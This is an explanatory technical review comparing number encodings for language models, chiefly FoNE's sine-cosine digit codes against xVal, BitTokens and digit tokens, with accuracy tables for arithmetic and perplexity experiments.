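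The input code therefore consists of pure waves, while the output code places each digit at one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. The input pair for period 100 depends on the whole number and puts 18 at 64.8°, but the output position for a tens digit of 1 is always 36°. A model that copied the input code for 18 to its output would write 28, because 64.8° is closer to the point for 2, at 72°, than to the point for 1.

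For 18 + 64, the input waves of period 100 are at 64.8° and 230.4°. These angles add up to 295.2°, which is the position of 82, so no carrying is necessary. But the decoder's point for a tens digit of 8 is at 288°. The extra 7.2° come from the 2 in the units place, and the network has to subtract them before decoding to get a clean tens digit.

### Storing a number as a length

xVal, which Golkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses one token per number but has no waves. It multiplies a learned vector by the number, so a larger number gets a longer vector. Language models regularly rescale their vectors to a standard length, a step called normalisation, which interferes with this code. xVal therefore has to squeeze all values into the range from −5 to 5, as Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*.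 If the numbers from 0 to 999,999 were spread evenly over that range, neighbours would be 0.00001 apart. Near 5, the 16-bit formats common in training can't represent so small a difference.

xVal also predicts a number as a single value instead of a series of digits. Zhou and colleagues point out that 1996.9999 would be an excellent estimate of 1997 by the standards of regression, but a model that is writing about the year 1997 can't use it.

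FoNE avoids the normalisation problem because every cosine–sine pair has length 1, so all numbers have codes of the same length. The digits depend only on the pairs' angles, which rescaling doesn't change.

Storing each digit as a plain value is less robust. When Zhou and colleagues encoded 567 as the list (5, 6, 7), the model reached 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six passes. The lists for 888 and 999 point in the same direction, so normalisation makes them almost identical, and the model often wrote 8 for 9. However, this is a weak baseline, because a code with ten separate dimensions for each digit would also survive normalisation, and their comparison doesn't include one.

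### Accuracy on arithmetic

For the main tests, Zhou and colleagues trained Transformers with about 38 million parameters from scratch, each on one kind of problem. In six-digit decimal addition, where numbers have up to three digits before the decimal point and three after it, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while ordinary number tokens needed 409,600. With 51,200 examples, FoNE made no errors on the test set.

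The next table compares accuracy after training on larger datasets. The multiplication column appears to be for four-digit numbers, since the largest answer has eight digits.

| Number code | Decimal addition | Five-digit subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Up to three digits per token | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
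| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

FoNE reached 100% accuracy on three-digit multiplication, but its training set contained 360,000 of the roughly 500,000 possible problems, counting a × b and b × a as one. Its 98.56% accuracy on four-digit multiplication is more impressive because the 720,000 training problems were only about 1.4% of the total.

Multiplication also needs much more data than addition. In a separate experiment with smaller training sets, FoNE reached 98.6% accuracy on four-digit addition with 5,000 training examples. It reached 35.1% on three-digit multiplication with 10,000 examples and 89.3% with 75,000.

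Standard 64-bit arithmetic isn't precise enough to compute the sines and cosines for numbers longer than 15 digits, so Zhou and colleagues split these numbers into groups of five digits, encode each group separately and join the codes into one vector. An eight-layer Transformer trained this way on 60-digit addition averaged 97.42% accuracy, using one pass through the network per answer.

### Which periods work

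Zhou and colleagues also changed the periods. "Period 5" means that they replaced 10 with 5 as the basic period and adjusted the longer periods to match.

| Basic periods | Decimal addition | Integer addition | Multiplication | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.52% | 1.55% | 3.67% | 4.64% |
| 7 | 3.64% | 0.02% | 1.91% | 0.24% |

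Period 10 alone does as well as all three periods together. Period 5 fails because digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at the same point on its circle. The model's wrong digits were consistently off by 5. If it had narrowed each digit to the two candidates and guessed between them, it would get all six digits right 1.6% of the time, which is very close to its accuracy in both addition tasks. The network seems to have learned to add, but the encoding couldn't distinguish the correct digit from the one 5 away.

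Ambiguity doesn't fully explain why period 7 fails. Only the digit pairs 0 and 7, 1 and 8, and 2 and 9 share a point on that circle, so a model that guessed within each pair would still get about 12% of six-digit answers right.

In a finer comparison of bases from 7 to 13, base 10 worked best but was not the only workable choice. Codes with base 11 and base 12 reached at least 99.7% on addition and subtraction, though they needed more training. On multiplication, accuracy fell from 99.25% with base 10 to 78.76% with base 11 and 54.14% with base 12. With base 13, it was below 6% on all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to digits that are too hard to tell apart, but neighbouring digits are 30° apart in base 12 and 27.7° apart in base 13. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain why accuracy on addition dropped from 99.78% to 1.06%, and a failed training run is at least as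 plausible.

FoNE also works on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus, even when its decimal periods don't match that modulus. Its accuracy was above 99% for all nine moduli tested, which ranged from 11 to 257. Ordinary tokens reached 99.99% for modulus 113 but only 0.89% for modulus 97. These accuracies don't show whether decimal waves also speed up learning, as waves matching the modulus did for Xu and colleagues.

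### Language modelling with FoNE

When Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) first released *FoNE*, they tested it only on numerical tasks and left its use in pretrained language models for future work. The 2026 version adds two experiments with ordinary text.

In the first, Zhou and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 10 billion tokens of web text, once for each number code. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

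| Number code | All tokens | Words only, in passages with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 52.6 | 67.4 |
| One token per digit | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| xVal | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| FoNE | 46.8 | 46.9 |

The figures for all tokens are hard to compare, because a number counts as one prediction under some codes and several under others. The figures for words mostly avoid this problem, and FoNE has the best score there too. But xVal, which conveys little more than a number's approximate size, achieves about nine-tenths of FoNE's improvement over ordinary tokens. Most of the benefit for text therefore doesn't depend on sines and cosines or exact digits. It may come from having a single token for each number.

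In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues started from a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters and kept its ordinary tokens. They computed a FoNE code for each number token and trained a linear layer to map the codes into the model's embedding space. They then continued pretraining on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, with and without the codes. The codes raised accuracy on four-digit addition from 51.35% to 59.00% and on five-digit subtraction from 24.95% to 33.95%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 38%.

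The model's own embeddings probably already had periodic components, as those of other Llama models do, so clean waves seem to provide something the learned components lack. The experiment doesn't show that the added features have to be waves, because it didn't test another exact code for numbers, such as separate dimensions for each digit.

### Why products are harder than sums

Kreitner and colleagues argue that sinusoidal codes are poorly suited to general arithmetic, although they start by noting that the codes make addition simple. To add two numbers, a network only has to add their angles on each circle, as in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. If each cosine–sine pair is written as a complex number, this means multiplying the two codes component by component. The sum's component at each period therefore depends only on the inputs' components at that period.

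Multiplication has no such rule. On the circle of period 10, 4 and 14 are at the same point. Adding 0.5 to each gives 4.5 and 14.5, which still coincide, but multiplying each by 0.5 gives 2 and 7, which are on opposite sides. So a network also needs the tens digit to place the product on this circle.

Kreitner and colleagues generalise this with a counting argument. If each component can take only P distinguishable values, a network that reads k components of x can distinguish at most P^k numbers. With P = 100 and a million possible inputs, it has to read at least three components, or it will fail to distinguish some pair of inputs x₁ and x₂. If x₁ · y and x₂ · y belong at different points on the output circle for some y, the network must get at least one of those products wrong.

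Their proof assumes that such a y always exists, but with whole numbers it doesn't always. The last digit of 18 × 64 is 2 because 8 × 4 = 32, and it would still be 2 if 18 were 118 or 5,018. So for whole numbers, the period-10 component of a product depends only on the period-10 components of the factors. The claim does hold for a period long enough to cover the whole range of inputs, because y = 1 separates any two of them.

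The other half of the argument concerns the steps a network needs to multiply. Long multiplication combines individual digits. For 18 × 64, the units give 8 · 4 = 32, the tens give 1 · 4 + 8 · 6 = 52 and the hundreds give 1 · 6 = 6. After carrying, the result is 1,152. But the position of 18 on the circle of period 100 depends on both the 1 and the 8. Kreitner and colleagues conclude that a network must recover the digits, multiply them, carry, and encode the result as waves again. Working with the mixed positions and separating the digits later doesn't avoid this work, and it makes rounding errors worse.

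This explains why multiplication is harder than addition for a sinusoidal code, but not how much harder multiplication is with a sinusoidal code than with other codes. Recovering a digit takes only two neighbouring circles. For example, 18 is 0.18 of the way around the circle of period 100 and 0.8 around the circle of period 10, so the tens digit is 10 · 0.18 − 0.8 = 1. A model with FoNE has to make this conversion even for addition, because its decoder requires separate digits. Long multiplication also involves combining digits and carrying in any base.

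Kreitner and colleagues also tried encoding the logarithm of each number. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, this makes multiplication component-wise, but addition no longer has a simple rule. They also tried giving a model both encodings and letting it select between them, but this failed.

### The comparison with BitTokens

Their own proposal, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers commonly store a decimal number. One bit gives the sign, 11 give the scale as a power of 2, and 52 give the digits in binary. Each bit becomes one dimension of the number's code, with the value −1 or 1. The code also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, 1/x, to help with division. As in FoNE, the model adds the code to the embedding of a [NUM] token. To write a number, the model predicts all 64 bits at once.

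Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on web text and six numerical tasks together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, far beyond the tests in *FoNE*. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

| Number code | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
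| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

FoNE does poorly on multiplication, as the argument predicts. It did so even when Kreitner and colleagues trained a model on multiplication alone, getting about a third of the leading digits right before its first error, while BitTokens got nearly all of them right.

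FoNE did worse than ordinary tokens on addition, which is more surprising because addition should be the task that suits sinusoidal codes best. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse on shorter numbers. The set-up may partly explain the result. Kreitner and colleagues gave FoNE periods for 17 whole-number digits and 32 decimal places, but a 64-bit number is accurate to only about 16 digits in total. Unless the software computes the waves in some other way, the shortest periods would mostly encode rounding errors. Splitting long numbers into groups, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, might have helped.

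The high BitTokens scores depend on the training order and an added reciprocal as well as on the use of bits. For the hardest tasks, training moved from easy problems to difficult ones. Without this ordering, the BitTokens score for multiplication, roughly the share of leading digits correct before the first error, fell from 0.991 to 0.385, while one token per digit scored 0.484. The ordering made a large difference to other codes but almost none to FoNE, which scored about 0.3 either way. For division, removing the reciprocal from BitTokens cut the score from 0.995 to 0.351 in a model trained only on that task. FoNE had no reciprocal, so the division results aren't a fair comparison of waves with bits.

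Replacing base 2 with base 10 in BitTokens reduced the multiplication score to 0.526, still well above FoNE's 0.300. This suggests that FoNE's disadvantage comes partly from its sines and cosines and partly from its decimal base.

The ICLR version of *FoNE* doesn't discuss BitTokens or the argument about multiplication. Its multiplication results are consistent with the argument, which is that products require more work, not that a network can't learn them. The results show that a small Transformer can do this work for numbers of up to four digits. It is an open question whether FoNE could reach similar accuracy on longer numbers with a better set-up.

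### Adding number features to ordinary tokens

Replacing all number tokens is a drastic change to an existing model. Some 2026 designs instead keep the tokens and add information about each number's value, much like the simplified FoNE for Llama.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, add a vector made from waves, the number's logarithm and its sign to the embedding of every token in a number. During fine-tuning they also train the model to predict digits, carries and the length of the answer from its hidden states. They then tested addition on numbers longer than any in training:

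| Model | Longest numbers in training | Version | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | plain | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | added features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | plain | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | added features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |

The features help, most of all just beyond the trained lengths, but accuracy still collapses once the numbers are a few digits longer. Barman and colleagues conclude that a good representation of numbers doesn't give a model the general rule for addition. The experiment is a limited test of waves in particular because the longest period is 10¹² by default, so the waves cover only the last 12 digits of each number and the logarithm gives only a rough idea of the rest. In Qwen3, a different aid that marks each digit's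 place in the number did better on the longest additions, with 34.2% accuracy.

Barman and colleagues also probed Llama's hidden state just before it writes an answer. A linear probe recovered the last digit of the sum with 12.7% accuracy after plain fine-tuning and 84.8% with the added features. Since the extra training tasks train the model on digits directly, one can't credit this improvement to the sines and cosines alone.

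Features other than sinusoids also help with arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* describes a model with an extra token before each number. A small network computes the token's embedding from the number's decimal digits. The model did better than models without the token on arithmetic with numbers of up to seven digits.

### What designed codes imply about learned embeddings

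FoNE shows that a periodic code is sufficient for exact addition and that a small Transformer can learn to use one from a few thousand examples. But the sines and cosines are built into the embeddings and training can't remove them, so the experiment can't explain why a language model would develop them on its own. Models could acquire a periodic code for reasons other than its usefulness for arithmetic, such as the contexts in which people write numbers.

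FoNE's designed code also differs from learned embeddings in its periods. For the numbers 0 to 999, it has power only at periods 10, 100 and 1,000. It has none at periods 2 and 5, where pretrained models have peaks. The theorem of Fu and colleagues implies that logistic regression can't recover remainders after division by 2 or 5 from FoNE's codes, although it can from the embeddings of released models. Models with FoNE still add perfectly, because their layers can compute these remainders from a number's position on the period-10 circle.

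Accurate addition therefore doesn't require periods 2 and 5 in the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these periods make learned embeddings more robust. Their comparison gives little support for this, since adding the two periods to FoNE improved multiplication by only 0.04 points and left the other tasks at 100%. A proper test would add noise to the embeddings and measure whether the version with all three periods stays more accurate.

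BitTokens did better in the direct comparison without any component of period 5 or 10, so the results also don't suggest that decimal waves are the best possible code. Between one power of 2 and the next, its bits repeat along the whole numbers, but their periods are powers of 2.

To connect the designed and learned codes, researchers could start pretraining from FoNE vectors and let training update them. If training on text added components of period 2 and 5, that would be evidence that it favours those periods even when a model already has an exact code for every digit.
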